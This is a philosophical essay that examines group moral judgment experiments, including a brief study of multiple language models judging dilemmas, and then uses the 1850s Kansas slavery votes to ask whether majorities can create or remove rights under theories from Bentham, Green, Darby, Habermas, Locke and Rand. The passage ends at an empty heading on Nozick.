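Keshmirian (2021), in *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, reports two experiments that she, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami published in the journal *Cognition* in 2022. In the first, 73 people came to a laboratory in 16 groups of four or five. They read 16 short stories in which someone broke a moral rule to benefit more people, and rated each decision from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). Some stories resembled the trolley and surgeon cases, but in others nobody had to kill anyone. In one, a journalist hides evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs. Unlike passengers in a lifeboat, the participants had nothing to gain from any of the decisions.

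Everyone first rated all 16 stories alone. The groups then discussed half of the stories for three minutes each and had to agree on a rating for each one. Afterward, everyone rated all the stories alone again. The average rating rose from 3.99 in private to 4.25 in the groups, and the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.45 times as high in the groups. In the final private ratings, people returned to their original level.

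The second experiment put 70 people into 15 groups on Zoom. The average rating rose from 3.87 when people rated alone to 4.11 in the group, then fell to 4.01 when they rated alone again. The rise was statistically significant, with odds about 1.3 times as high, but the fall was not. The researchers chose the eight stories by the size of their effects in the first experiment, which makes the second a weaker check than it would have been with new stories. In both experiments the shift was about a quarter of a point, and the averages were close to 4, the neutral midpoint. A shift that small might change a judgment, but probably only in a close case.

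Keshmirian favours the explanation that approving of a broken rule is stressful and that being in a group reduces that stress. Participants in the second experiment answered ten questions about their anxiety after each stage, and their scores were an estimated 3.7 points lower after the group stage than after the first private one. She found two other explanations less convincing. A wish to look virtuous should have made people stricter in groups, but they did not become stricter. If they had instead persuaded one another with good arguments, they should have kept their new opinions afterwards, and they did not.

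However, the stress scores fell by almost as much again when people went back to judging alone. If lower stress makes people more willing to approve of a broken rule, their ratings should have risen further then. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so they may have grown calmer because they already knew the stories.

Whatever the cause, Keshmirian concludes that people agreed to group ratings they did not necessarily share. This weakens the authority of a unanimous verdict. If five members of an ethics committee together approve something that each would hesitate over alone, their unanimity is much less impressive than that of the track workers at breakfast.

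### More attention to results, or less regard for rules?

A group might become more willing to approve of killing one person to save five because it cares more about the five, or because it cares less about the rule against killing. The usual dilemmas cannot distinguish these explanations, since both make approval more likely. Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a statistical model to tell them apart.

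The model needs several versions of each dilemma, including some where breaking the moral norm would do more harm than good. It then estimates three probabilities. *C* is the chance that the consequences determine a person's answer. *N* is the chance that the norm determines it if the consequences do not, and *I* is the chance that someone guided by neither prefers to do nothing. When a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the chance of approving the act is *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). When the forbidden act would do more harm than good, the chance is (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

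Here is an invented example in which people judging alone have *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.5:

| Who is judging | Approve killing one to save five | Approve killing five to save one |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 40% | 20% |
| A group that attends more to consequences (*C* = 0.4) | 55% | 15% |
| A group with less regard for norms (*N* = 0.125) | 55% | 35% |

Both groups are equally ready to kill one person to save five, and they differ only in the other version of the dilemma. Rokosz and colleagues found that real groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but no less sensitive to norms and no readier to act in general. That counts against the fear that people lose their conscience in groups. But the one person whose death would save five is still in more danger from either kind of group than from an individual. Bertram Gawronski, who co-wrote the study, helped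 develop the model it uses, and other psychologists doubt that the model measures the three influences properly.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave similar dilemmas to six language models. Two or three copies of the same model exchanged messages for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment. Working in a group nearly doubled the odds of a higher acceptability rating in dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as by pushing them, but made no significant difference in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as pulling a switch. The researchers argue that the mechanism differs from the human one because the groups were either less sensitive to norms or more impartial between strangers and familiar people, depending on the model. Newer models may behave differently.

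### Moving towards the group's own majority

By contrast, two studies presented in 2025 and described in Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* found evidence against a general shift towards better consequences in groups. Both were preregistered, meaning that the predictions were recorded before the data were collected. Participants judged ten dilemmas alone, in groups and alone again. They rated how acceptable it was to choose the option with the better results and how far morality required it, then did the same for the option that kept to the moral rule. Groups found both options more acceptable and neither as strongly required, as if they had settled on the least that everyone could agree to.

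If groups become more tolerant of every option, that might explain part of Keshmirian's result. Her participants rated only the choice that broke the rule, so their ratings would have risen even if they were no more eager to save more people. This explains Rokosz and colleagues' findings less convincingly, because a general tolerance for whatever someone proposes to do would probably have appeared in their model as less reluctance to act.

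Germar also found that groups moved further towards the opinion that most of their members already held. In Keshmirian's first experiment, the group's rating tended to follow its members' earlier private ratings. If four members of a committee of five lean towards or against letting the surgeon operate, discussion may make the committee more confident in that view. What happens to the patient would then depend on who was appointed, and the committee would express more confidence than its members had when they arrived.

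The studies differ on whether a group decision changes people's later private judgments. Germar's participants changed theirs, while Keshmirian's did not, though she acknowledges that longer discussions might have had a different effect. In an experiment on dividing money by Doerrenberg and Feldhaus (2023), people who had opposed their group's decision behaved differently when they next decided alone, possibly because they were making up for what the group had done. Someone's later behaviour therefore may not show whether the group persuaded them.

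### Being the deciding vote

Economists have tested whether people are more willing to do something wrong for money when they act in groups, often by giving them a choice that really hurts someone else rather than a story to rate. Schweizer and Szech mention execution teams, death-penalty juries and shooting squads as extreme examples of groups given morally difficult tasks. If each member feels only part of the guilt, a group might do what no member would do alone.

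It is hard to test whether people feel less guilty about causing harm when they decide as a group. *Moral transgressions by groups* (Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser, 2021) discusses an earlier experiment in which people could take €10 or give it up to save a mouse's life. In groups of eight, all eight mice died if even one member took the money, and more people took it than when they decided alone. But a member who expected someone else to take the money had little reason to refuse, since the mice would die anyway. Her choice made a difference only if the other seven all refused. If she thought there was a 1 in 20 chance of that, taking the money would kill 8 × 1/20 = 0.4 mice on average, compared with one if she decided alone. She might have taken it because she expected to do less harm, not because she felt less guilty.

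Feess and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at deciding votes, which would change the result if the voter switched sides. They recruited 4,680 people online and put them in groups of three. Each group voted on whether to take $1.50 meant for Make-A-Wish, a charity for seriously ill children, and split it equally. The group needed one, two or three yes votes to take the money, depending on the version. In some versions, one member said how she would vote if neither, one or both of the others voted yes, and the researchers used her answer for the case where hers was the deciding vote.

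| Yes votes needed | Yes votes when all three voted at once | Yes votes by deciding voters | Yes votes by deciding voters when chance replaced the other two votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 49% | 50% |
| Two | 73% | 63% | 57% |
| Three | 79% | 78% | 67% |

Every deciding voter alone determined whether the charity lost the money, and each stood to gain the same 50 cents. Yet 78% voted to take the money when the rule required unanimity, compared with 49% when one vote was enough. Under unanimity, the other two voters had already voted yes, and either could have prevented the loss by voting no. When one vote was enough, the other two had both voted no, so a yes vote would have gone against them.

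*Guilt in Voting and Public Good Games* (Rothenhäusler, Schweizer and Szech, 2016) models mathematically how people share guilt. In a simplified version, suppose a voter would gain 50 cents by voting yes. Her guilt would be equivalent to losing 20 cents that she cannot share, plus 66 cents that she splits equally with everyone whose vote was needed. If her vote alone is enough, her guilt is equivalent to losing 86 cents, so she refuses. If two votes are needed, it is equivalent to losing 20 + 33 = 53 cents, and she still refuses. If three are needed, it falls to 20 + 22 = 42 cents, so she votes yes.

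She might also want to agree with the others. To separate the two motives, Feess and colleagues ran a version in which random votes replaced the other two members' votes in the count. The deciding voter knew what the other members wanted, but they could no longer stop her, so she could not share responsibility with them. The share voting yes rose by 17 percentage points between the one-vote rule and unanimity, instead of 27 in the closest comparable version. This suggests that the wish to agree accounted for more than half of the effect and shared responsibility for the rest, although the evidence for shared responsibility is weaker. When both other members wanted the money, about two-thirds of deciding voters chose to take it under all three rules.

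### Does unanimity still protect anyone?

Feess (2021) concludes that unanimity rules meant to prevent violations of moral norms call for caution, because they can make each member more willing to vote for a violation. But unanimity also requires more yes votes. Based on how often individuals voted yes when all three members voted at once, a group would take the money about 96% of the time if one yes vote was enough, 82% if it needed two, and 49% if it needed all three (0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79). Unanimity still protected the charity best, but the last figure would have been 30% if people had voted yes only as often as they did under the one-vote rule.

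Discussion could further weaken the protection gained by requiring more votes. Feess found that communication makes members more likely to vote the same way and narrows the difference between voting rules. If all three members always voted alike, requiring three votes would give no more protection than requiring one, because nobody would use their veto against the others.

Outsiders also seem to divide responsibility among the members of a group. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) asked 1,002 Americans to read stories about people who do wrong alone or in a group. In one story, Stacey notices that a climbing harness is faulty, straps Kate into it anyway and lets her fall to her death. Readers thought Stacey deserved less punishment if two other people had done it with her. They did not reduce the punishment for acting in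 a group when an attempted murder failed, which suggests that they saw each member as a smaller part of the cause of the death. The law in many American states is stricter and can hold everyone who takes part in a deadly felony responsible for the death.

Kate's right gives a reason to prefer the stricter view. Stacey and her companions each had a full duty to Kate not to kill her. Perhaps each of them deserves a lighter sentence, but Kate's loss is no smaller because three people killed her.

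### Voting compared with deciding alone

Three experiments with almost 2,000 people compared majority voting, or a close variant of it, with individual choice. They found no evidence that voting makes people less moral.

In the first experiment, 574 students in Sweden chose between about $7.50 for themselves and 20 doses of measles vaccine for children. Of those deciding alone, 21.1% took the money. In groups of 49, where the majority decided for everyone, 21.4% voted to take it. So few people wanted the money that the majority would almost certainly choose the vaccine, and a single selfish vote would not change what the voter or the children received. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what people would do if their votes mattered.

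The second experiment, which was a better test, let 704 people in groups of five take money from donations to four charities. On average, people took the money 51% of the time when they decided alone and voted to take it 44% of the time under majority rule. If each member votes independently and has a 44% chance of voting yes, the other four will split evenly in about 36% of cases, so one person's vote would often have been decisive. People who thought their vote was likely to be decisive were neither more nor less selfish than the rest.

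In the third experiment, 705 people proposed how much to take, up to 30 tokens, and each group of five took the middle proposal. The average was 17.2 tokens, compared with 16.7 among people who decided alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These results are compatible with those of Feess and colleagues, who compared different voting rules but did not compare voting with deciding alone. Together, the experiments suggest that voting does not automatically make people more selfish, but that people find it easier to vote for a wrong when they know others have already agreed to it. The amounts were small, and it is doubtful that any particular child had a claim right to the money. People might be much more reluctant to vote to kill someone, or much more willing to do so if their own lives depended on it.

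### How far to trust a group's verdict

Condorcet's argument gives less support to a group's verdict if the members have adjusted their opinions to one another. A hospital committee could partly address this by asking members to write down their opinions before they talk and again after they go home. If they supported a proposal only during the meeting, the hospital would have good reason to wait before acting on it.

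The measurements don't show which of the two opinions was correct. Suppose the committee becomes more willing to let the surgeon take the young man's organs after a discussion. People who agree about every measurement could still disagree about whether the committee's judgment had improved. A utilitarian could say that the discussion made its members think properly about the five patients, while someone who believes in side constraints could say that it made them lose sight of the young man's right.

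In *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, Gawronski, Ng and Dale review attempts to draw moral conclusions from this kind of research. The best-known are by the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that people object more strongly to a sacrifice when it requires physical force, and that this is a reason to trust their objections less, because the use of force seems morally irrelevant. A similar argument applies to groups. Whether four other people are in the room seems irrelevant to whether the surgeon may kill his patient, so if someone's answer depends on it, at least one of her answers is unreliable. The experiment cannot show which one, so to find out she still has to examine the reasons for and against killing him.

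None of these groups included the person who would bear the loss. The participants in Munich did not need the agreement of anyone on the tracks, and no sick child had a vote on how the charity spent its money. Even if experiments showed that groups judge such sacrifices more carefully than individuals do, the young man in the clinic would still not have consented to the operation.

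## Slavery in Kansas: can a community's vote create or remove a right?

In the 1850s the settlers of Kansas voted on whether to allow slavery, but the people they might enslave had no vote. Supporters called this arrangement popular sovereignty. It raises a larger question than the trolley and lifeboat cases, where the issue is whether numbers could justify acting against a right that someone already has. The settlers' vote was supposed to decide whether Black people in Kansas would have a right to freedom at all.

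### Three votes on one constitution

Since 1820 the Missouri Compromise had banned slavery from most of the northern land the United States had bought from France. Stephen Douglas, a senator from Illinois, wrote the 1854 law that lifted the ban. As quoted in House Divided's *1854 Kansas-Nebraska Act*, the law left settlers "perfectly free to form and regulate their domestic institutions" as they chose, within the limits of the US Constitution.

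Congress also decided who could vote in the first election. *An Act to Organize the Territory of Kansas* limited the vote to free white men over 21 who lived in the territory, and let the legislature they elected decide who could vote after that. According to *Census* (1912), in *Kansas: a cyclopedia of state history*, officials counted 8,501 residents in early 1855. Of these, 2,905 could vote, 151 were free Black people and 192 were enslaved.

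In 1857 a convention in Lecompton wrote a constitution for the future state. The Kansas Historical Society's *Kansas Constitutions* explains that a little over 2,000 pro-slavery voters had elected the delegates, who did not let the public reject the constitution. Voters could only choose it "with slavery" or "without slavery", and even the second option let owners keep the people they already enslaved. Free-state settlers, who opposed slavery, refused to take part. Two weeks later their own legislature held another vote that allowed people to reject the whole document, and the pro-slavery party stayed away. Congress then ordered a third vote.

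| Date | For, with slavery | For, without slavery | Against the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 1857 | 6,226 | 569 | Not an option |
| 4 January 1858 | 138 | 23 | 10,226 |
| 2 August 1858 | 1,926 | Not an option | 11,812 |

In December 92% voted for slavery, and in January 98% rejected the constitution, though hardly anyone had changed their mind. *The Road to Disunion* (Freehling, 2007) gives 6,266 votes for slavery in December, while Cutler's *History of the State of Kansas* gives 6,143 and reports that 3,012 of them were fraudulent, including 1,266 from Oxford, a hamlet with about six houses. Without the fraudulent votes, slavery would still have won by 3,131 to 569. The boycott and the wording of the ballot made this majority possible, and the fraud enlarged it. Cutler estimates that about 13,000 of the territory's 17,000 voters opposed slavery.

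The majority on the free-state side depended on how votes were counted. Its delegates met to decide whether to take part in an election for state officers under the constitution they hated. They favored taking part by 45 to 44 when counted individually, but opposed it by 75 to 64 when counted by district. The delegates who favored taking part then held a mass meeting and reversed the decision.

Voting down the constitution did not free anyone. The Kansas Historical Society's *Slavery in Kansas Territory* records that slavery stayed legal until February 1860, when the territorial legislature abolished it over the governor's veto. The voters who rejected slavery did not accept Black people as equals either. The constitution under which Kansas became a state in 1861 gave the vote only to white men.

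### Douglas's case for local self-government

Douglas broke with President James Buchanan, the leader of his own party, because Buchanan wanted Congress to admit Kansas under the Lecompton constitution. In Lincoln and Douglas's *Seventh Joint Debate*, held in Alton, Illinois, in October 1858, Douglas said he had fought the constitution because a small minority had acted in the majority's name, not because of slavery. He said that if the people of Kansas wanted a slave state, "they have a right to have it".

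Douglas gave several reasons for leaving the matter to each community. *Seventh Debate between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen A. Douglas* includes his argument that laws suited to the mountains of Vermont would not suit the rice plantations of South Carolina. He also pointed out that twelve of the original thirteen states had allowed slavery, and he thought a national vote at that time would have imposed it on the whole country. In his 1859 essay *The Dividing Line Between Federal and Local Authority*, he added that colonial Virginia had tried to limit the slave trade by taxing it, but the British king blocked its laws.

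These examples show that a larger majority may be no kinder than a smaller one, but not that either has the right to enslave people. Douglas also held that political communities had an inalienable right to govern themselves, and that Britain had violated it. He therefore relied on at least one right that did not depend on what those in power decided, but he recognized it for communities and not for the people they enslaved.

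Douglas could call the vote self-government only because he left Black people out of the community that governed itself. He said that white men had established the government for white men, and that the words "all men are created equal" in the Declaration of Independence referred only to white men. He denied that this meant Black people had to be slaves, and thought they should have every right consistent with the safety of society, but he left each state to decide which rights those were.

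### Lincoln on consent

Abraham Lincoln, then a lawyer returning to politics, replied to Douglas at Peoria in October 1854 with his *Speech on the Repeal of the Missouri Compromise*. He accepted that communities should manage their own affairs, and said he would not trouble himself with the oyster laws of Virginia. But he argued that whether slavery was such an affair depended on whether a Black person was a man. If so, white settlers who voted for slavery were governing other people as well as themselves, which Lincoln called despotism. Douglas often mocked his opponents for thinking white settlers good enough to govern themselves but not good enough to govern a few Black people. Lincoln answered that "no man is good enough to govern another man, without that other's consent".

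Lincoln also asked why the settlers of a territory should make the decision. Douglas's supporters said that the settlers had the most at stake. Lincoln replied that, by that test, each settler should decide for himself whether to own slaves. The nation then had 31 states, and he asked why 31 citizens of Nebraska had a better right to stop a thirty-second from owning slaves than the 31 states had to keep slavery out of a thirty-second state. The test can be taken further than Lincoln took it, since the man who would be enslaved has more at stake than any settler.

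Lincoln stated his principle in two ways that lead to different results. He said that nobody may govern another person without that person's consent, and also that self-government means giving all the governed "an equal voice". An equal voice would not have protected the enslaved people of Kansas. Even if all 192 of them, including children, had voted in 1855, the existing voters would have outnumbered them fifteen to one. Requiring each person's consent would have protected them, but it would also let Ruth ignore the vote about the bins. Lincoln needed a rule that let majorities decide some things and not others, and his remark about oyster laws is only the start of one.

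He did not follow either version very far himself. In the same speech he said he was not arguing for political or social equality between the races. He thought most white people would never accept it, and that such a widespread feeling, "whether well or ill founded", could not safely be ignored. He also wanted the territories kept free partly as homes for white people.

At Alton, Lincoln attacked Douglas for saying he did not care whether slavery was "voted up or voted down". He argued that nobody who thought slavery wrong could logically be indifferent to the result. This is a fair criticism of Douglas but not of popular sovereignty. As Waldron's speed limit example showed, a voter can care very much about the right answer and still accept that the majority may decide. Lincoln's argument about consent is stronger because in it he denied that the decision belonged to the settlers.

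### Any reason for enslaving B might apply to A

In Lincoln's *Notes Regarding Slavery*, a fragment he almost certainly wrote after the Kansas-Nebraska Act passed, A tries to prove that he may enslave B. If A's reason is that he has lighter skin, then he must be a slave to the first person he meets whose skin is lighter still. If his reason is that he is more intelligent, he must be a slave to anyone more intelligent than him. And if his reason is that enslaving B is in his interest, then B may enslave him whenever that is in B's interest.

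This argument works well against reasons that come in degrees, since almost everyone meets someone who has more of the relevant quality. It works less well if A simply says that white people may enslave Black people, because that rule never exposes A to slavery. Lincoln would then have to ask why race matters when other differences do not, and A might be unable to answer without conceding the argument. Some philosophers have tried to base a full defence of rights on this kind of consistency.

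Lincoln's argument can also be applied to voting, though he did not do so himself. Suppose A's reason for enslaving B is that a majority voted for it. In a town of 100 voters, 51 vote to enslave the other 49, who lose their votes. Then 26 of the 51 vote to enslave the other 25. If this continues, each time by the smallest possible majority, the number of free people falls to 14, 8, 5, 3 and then 2. After seven valid votes, two people own the other 98. Anyone who voted yes the first time had about an even chance of being enslaved by the second vote, and could not complain that the second majority had used a different rule.

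A defender of majority rule can answer that voters should never have the power to take away other people's votes. That is a good answer, but it makes voting one right that a majority cannot override.

### Bentham on natural rights

Lincoln assumed that enslaved people had a right to freedom before any government acknowledged it. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, thought that there were no such rights. In *Anarchical Fallacies*, which he wrote in the 1790s about the French Declaration of the Rights of Man, he called natural rights "simple nonsense" and the idea that no government could abolish them "nonsense upon stilts". He argued that rights come from laws that impose duties on other people, and that having a good reason to want a right does not mean the right exists.

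Bentham also thought that talk of natural rights was dangerous, because nobody can look them up, so anyone can claim one and refuse to obey a government that disagrees. The Lecompton constitution, for example, declared that the right of property was "before and higher than any constitutional sanction" and that owning a slave was as inviolable as owning anything else. It also forbade amendments affecting the ownership of slaves. This ban resembles in form the clause that protects human dignity in the German Basic Law, but it protected slaveholders. Both sides in Kansas could therefore claim a right that no vote could remove.

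However, people making opposite claims does not show that neither claim is true. Lincoln could give reasons why a person is not property, while the slaveholders' clause only asserted that some people were. Bentham's own standard, the greatest happiness, is also open to dispute, and he did not think this made it nonsense.

Bentham opposed slavery. He wrote in 1789 that the blackness of someone's skin was no reason to abandon them to a tormentor, and he could condemn slavery for the suffering it caused. But on his view, an enslaved person in Kansas in 1855 had no right to be free until the law changed.

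### Green, Martin and Darby

Like Bentham's account, recognition accounts make rights depend on other people, but most do not require a law. The English philosopher T. H. Green, who lectured on political obligation at Oxford in 1879 and 1880, said that "rights are made by recognition". He thought of a right as a power that a society secures for its members because their use of it contributes to a good they share. When Ruth says the car is hers, she expects Tom and Peter to see a reason to leave it alone, because they all benefit from living among people who respect each other's things. On Green's view, without some shared understanding of this kind, she would want the car and perhaps be strong enough to defend it, but she would have no right to it.

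The American philosopher Rex Martin gave a more practical argument in *A System of Rights* (1993). He described a right as an established way of acting or of being treated. A supposed right that nobody acknowledges or upholds does not yet guide anyone's conduct. Someone might still have a morally valid claim to that treatment, but Martin thought the claim becomes a right in the full sense only when a society recognises and maintains it.

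In *Rights, Race, and Recognition* (2009), Derrick Darby argued that all rights, moral as well as legal, come from social practices of treating people as having them, and that people do not have rights simply because they are human or rational. He held that the history of American slavery and racism, where this idea seems hardest to accept, should not lead us to reject it. In his view, a society that treated Black people as having no rights denied them a status that only people's conduct could give them, rather than overlooking something they had by nature.

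### What slavery did to Marcus Freeman

Marcus Lindsay Freeman, whose recollections the Kansas Historical Society quotes, was born into slavery in Kentucky in 1836. His owner gave him to a grandson, Thomas Bayne, when both were babies. Bayne's mother had died, so Freeman's mother raised the two boys together. Bayne took Freeman to Kansas in 1854 and later let him live in Kansas City, where Freeman married and paid Bayne $200 a year for the use of his own time.

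If rights require recognition, it seems that Freeman had no right to freedom, and so Bayne did not violate one. W. D. Ross pressed this objection against the recognition view in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He argued that if slaves gain a moral right to be free only when most people think they should be, they gain it at the moment when one person's change of mind turns a minority into a majority. In Kansas, one undecided settler could then have determined whether Freeman had a right to freedom. A recognition theorist can reply that practices take years to form and do not depend on one person's opinion. Even so, Freeman would have had no right to freedom until the practice formed.

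Green had a better answer. He thought that slaves had an implicit right to freedom because they already lived in social relations with other people, which showed that they could share in a common good. Freeman fits this description well. His mother raised the man who owned him. He maintained a marriage, earned wages and made the yearly payments that Bayne relied on him to make. Bayne treated him as able to make and keep agreements but denied him the rights that usually go with that ability.

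At Peoria, Lincoln used similar evidence against slaveholders. He pointed out that southern members of Congress had joined in making the African slave trade punishable by death, though nobody would hang a man for selling wild horses. He added that Southerners refused to shake hands with slave dealers. The country also had 433,643 free Black people, who would have been worth over $200 million as slaves. Lincoln thought that only a sense of justice could have persuaded owners to give up so much money. If he was right, slaveholders already partly recognised that Black people had a right to freedom, even though their laws denied it.

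Green's answer depends on how much contact with other people a right requires. Suppose a ship lands a captive who shares no language with anyone in Kansas, and his owner keeps him alone. If he has a right to freedom because he is capable of joining a community, then recognition seems unnecessary, and Green's view becomes something close to a reason-based account. If he needs actual relations with other people, his owner can prevent him from having the right by isolating him, so the view rewards the crueller owner.

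Darby argued that we can condemn slavery without finding hidden recognition of rights or saying that it violated rights people already had. Slavery was cruel, degraded people and caused enormous suffering, all excellent reasons to abolish it. An enslaved person would gain little practical help from a right that nobody respected.

But this explanation is incomplete. Violating a person's claim right wrongs that person in particular. Cruelty to Freeman might be wrong because cruelty is bad, but if Bayne owed nothing to Freeman himself, it is hard to explain why Freeman in particular could demand his freedom or repayment for his labour. This matters for the Lecompton constitution, which would have allowed the legislature to free slaves against their owners' wishes only if it paid the owners in full. Darby could say that Freeman deserved the money more because he had suffered and the owner had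 not. That is a reason to help Freeman, but it does not quite account for the thought that the money belonged to him.

### Who belongs, and who can be wrong

Anyone who holds that rights depend on recognition must specify whose recognition counts. A first vote cannot settle this, because someone must already have decided who may take part in it. Suppose Tom and Peter vote two to one that Ruth is no longer a member of the household. They can then vote unanimously to take her car. The settlers of Kansas did not need to vote to exclude anyone, since Congress had already barred Black people and all women from voting. In South Carolina, where more than half the population was enslaved, such exclusions let a minority of the population count as the majority.

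One rule is to include everyone who has to live under the decision. It would have included Freeman and excluded the many Missourians who crossed the border to vote. Another, which Angell and Huseby propose, is to include everyone whom the decision affects. That might also include the Missourians, and Lincoln said that the whole nation had an interest in the territories. Both rules include the enslaved, but neither comes from a vote of the people already included. Under either rule, the enslaved people of Kansas would still have been heavily outnumbered.

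A community also needs to be able to discover that it was wrong. Recognition theorists can explain some mistakes. Settlers might have believed falsely that Black people could not manage their own lives, or applied their principles to only some people. But if a slave society had its facts right, applied its principles consistently and had no principle that counted against slavery, then on a strict recognition account its members would be correct to say that their slaves had no right to be free, even if they were cruel.

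This makes it hard to understand reformers. When an abolitionist in 1855 said that Freeman had a right to freedom, she seemed to be giving a reason to change the law. Bentham would say she was wishing that such a right existed, and Green would say she was pointing to what her neighbours' conduct already implied. Martin's account explains her words best. She was stating a morally valid claim and asking her society to turn it into a right.

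But Martin's valid claim is much like what people expect a moral right to be. It exists before anyone acknowledges it, and it gives others a reason to change their conduct. Nothing suggests that a vote could make it invalid. If Martin is correct, the settlers could create or remove the protection that Freeman needed, but their vote could not determine whether he ought to have it. Martin and Lincoln then disagree largely about when to use the word "right".

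### Habermas: rights that make self-government possible

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that individual rights and popular sovereignty presuppose each other. He was trying to avoid choosing between rights that exist before politics and rights that a majority grants. People can govern themselves only if each has a secure legal status and enough freedom to form and express opinions. But they must also govern themselves to work out what these freedoms should include, since otherwise a ruler would decide for them.

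Habermas started from the principle that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a reasonable discussion. He then asked what rights people must give each other to live together under such laws. His answer includes equal liberties, membership in the legal community, access to the courts and an equal chance to take part in making laws. It also includes the living conditions people need to use these rights. He left citizens to decide details such as how long a trial can last or where a protest can take place, but they cannot abolish the equal standing that makes their decisions legitimate.

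This explains what went wrong in Kansas better than fraud does. Even if every settler had voted honestly in December 1857, the result would have denied some people the standing to take part in later decisions. The same reasoning explains why the town of 100 voters should not hold even its first vote, because each new majority removes part of the public whose approval is supposed to make the law legitimate.

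Charles Larmore, an American philosopher, objected that Habermas had not really treated rights and self-government as equally basic. The demand that laws be acceptable to everyone affected seems to rest on a duty to respect each person, which citizens do not create by agreeing to it. Habermas could reply that anyone who seriously tries to justify a law to other people already accepts the demand. That is a fair reply to Douglas, who spent years defending his law in public, but a weaker one to a slaveholder who never thought he had to justify himself to the people he owned.

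## Can reasoning establish rights without a vote?

On a reason-based account, the voters of Kansas could take away the legal protection of Marcus Freeman's freedom but not his right to it. Tibor Machan, a libertarian philosopher, defends this kind of view. In *The Democratic Ideal*, he writes that a right is a constraint on other people, so if the constraint is justified, it is justified however many of those people there are. That seems correct, but the argument depends almost entirely on the constraint being justified, and someone still has to show that it is.

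John Locke, Ayn Rand, Alan Gewirth and T. M. Scanlon each tried to establish rights by reasoning, without a vote. A harsher version of the trolley case is a useful test of their arguments. In this version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push Sam in front of it, and the six workers vote five to one to push him. Most people think pushing him would be wrong, so a good argument for rights should explain why.

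### Locke: nobody is made for another's use

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke imagined people living without a government, which he called the state of nature. He argued that even there, people could know through reason that they should not harm one another in life, health, liberty or possessions. One reason he gave was that people are equals with the same faculties, so nobody can treat others as if they were "made for one another's uses". The other was that God made people, so they are his property and should live for as long as he pleases.

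The appeal to God is the weakest step. Some people do not believe in God, and even if Sam belongs to God, that does not establish a duty to Sam himself, which a claim right requires. If Tom smashes Ruth's chair, he wrongs Ruth, not the chair. Pushing Sam might similarly wrong God.

Locke's best defence is to rely on equality alone. Nothing about the five workers gives them authority over Sam, and neither does their agreement with one another. However, they could reply that they claim no superiority, because they would accept the same rule if one of them were in Sam's place. Equality clearly rules out a principle that exempts the five, but it is harder to show that it rules out one that applies to everybody.

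The five might also point out that Locke required people to preserve others only when their own preservation "comes not in competition". He was describing a duty to save people, and it is unclear whether he also meant to relax the ban on killing them. Even if he did, the exception would not cover a bystander who pushed Sam, because the bystander is not in danger.

### Locke's argument for majority rule

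In the same book Locke argued that a majority may bind everyone else. People are naturally free, so only a person's own consent can put him under a government. When everyone in a group agrees to form one community, they become a single body, and a body can move in only one direction at a time. Locke thought it must go where "the greater force" carries it, and he took that force to be the majority. Requiring unanimity would dissolve the community almost immediately, since some members would always be ill or away on business and the rest would have conflicting interests. And if members could ignore any decision they disliked, their original agreement would have committed them to nothing.

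Locke's comparison of a community to a moving body is poor, because the larger group is not always the more forceful one. Forty determined people can pull harder than sixty who hardly care. Locke also let communities require more than a majority if their members expressly agreed, so he treated majority rule as a default. The practical part of his argument is much better. People who want to live under common laws need some way to make them when they disagree, and they can all see this before they know which votes they will lose.

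The same argument limits what the majority may do. Members give up only the power "necessary to the ends for which they unite", and they unite to protect their lives, liberty and possessions. Locke also denied that a person is free to destroy himself, except perhaps for some nobler purpose than staying alive. Sam therefore never had a general power to take his own life, so he could not have given that power to the other workers by joining their community.

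Taxes are a harder case for Locke. Harvard's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on justice, asks how representatives of a mere majority can tax people who have an unalienable right to property. Locke answered that people tacitly consent by choosing to live in the society. But the German court rejected a similar argument about airline passengers, and staying in one's native country is hardly better evidence of consent than buying a ticket. Machan reports that Willmoore Kendall even read Locke as a believer in unlimited majority rule. That reading is hard to reconcile with Locke's account of why people form governments, since they would be giving up their rights to an authority meant to protect those rights.

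### Rand: what a reasoning being needs

Ayn Rand (1905–1982), a Russian-born American novelist who called her philosophy Objectivism, tried to derive rights without relying on God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), she began by defining a value as something one acts to gain or keep. She argued that only a being with something to lose can have values, and that the most basic thing a living being can lose is its life. Its own life is therefore its ultimate value, by which it should judge everything else.

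Rand (1963) argued in *Man's Rights* that human beings survive by thinking and acting on their own judgment, which they cannot do properly when other people coerce them. Each person therefore needs freedom from physical force, and rights are the principles that protect this freedom. Property matters because people have to support themselves by their own effort. If Tom could take whatever Ruth earned, she would have no secure way to live.

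Critics have objected that if Ruth has rights only because she needs them to survive, she has no right to waste her property or ruin her health. A good reply, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that her need explains why she has rights at all but does not restrict her to using them wisely.

In extracts collected in the Ayn Rand Institute's *Collective Rights*, Rand says that a group has no rights beyond those of its members, and that nobody gains or loses rights by joining one. On this view, the five workers together have no right to push Sam, because none of them has that right alone. Rand accepted voting as a way to choose the practical means of carrying out a society's basic principles, but the Institute also quotes her as saying that a majority may not "vote away the rights of a minority".

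Her argument about groups is stronger than it needs to be. Many people think that a nation has a right to govern itself, or that a linguistic group has a right to use its language in public life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes these as rights that belong to the group itself and can't be reduced to the rights of its members. Someone could accept such rights and still deny that a group may kill one of its members to save the others. Sam's argument requires only that he did not lose his right to life by joining the group.

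### Nozick's criticism

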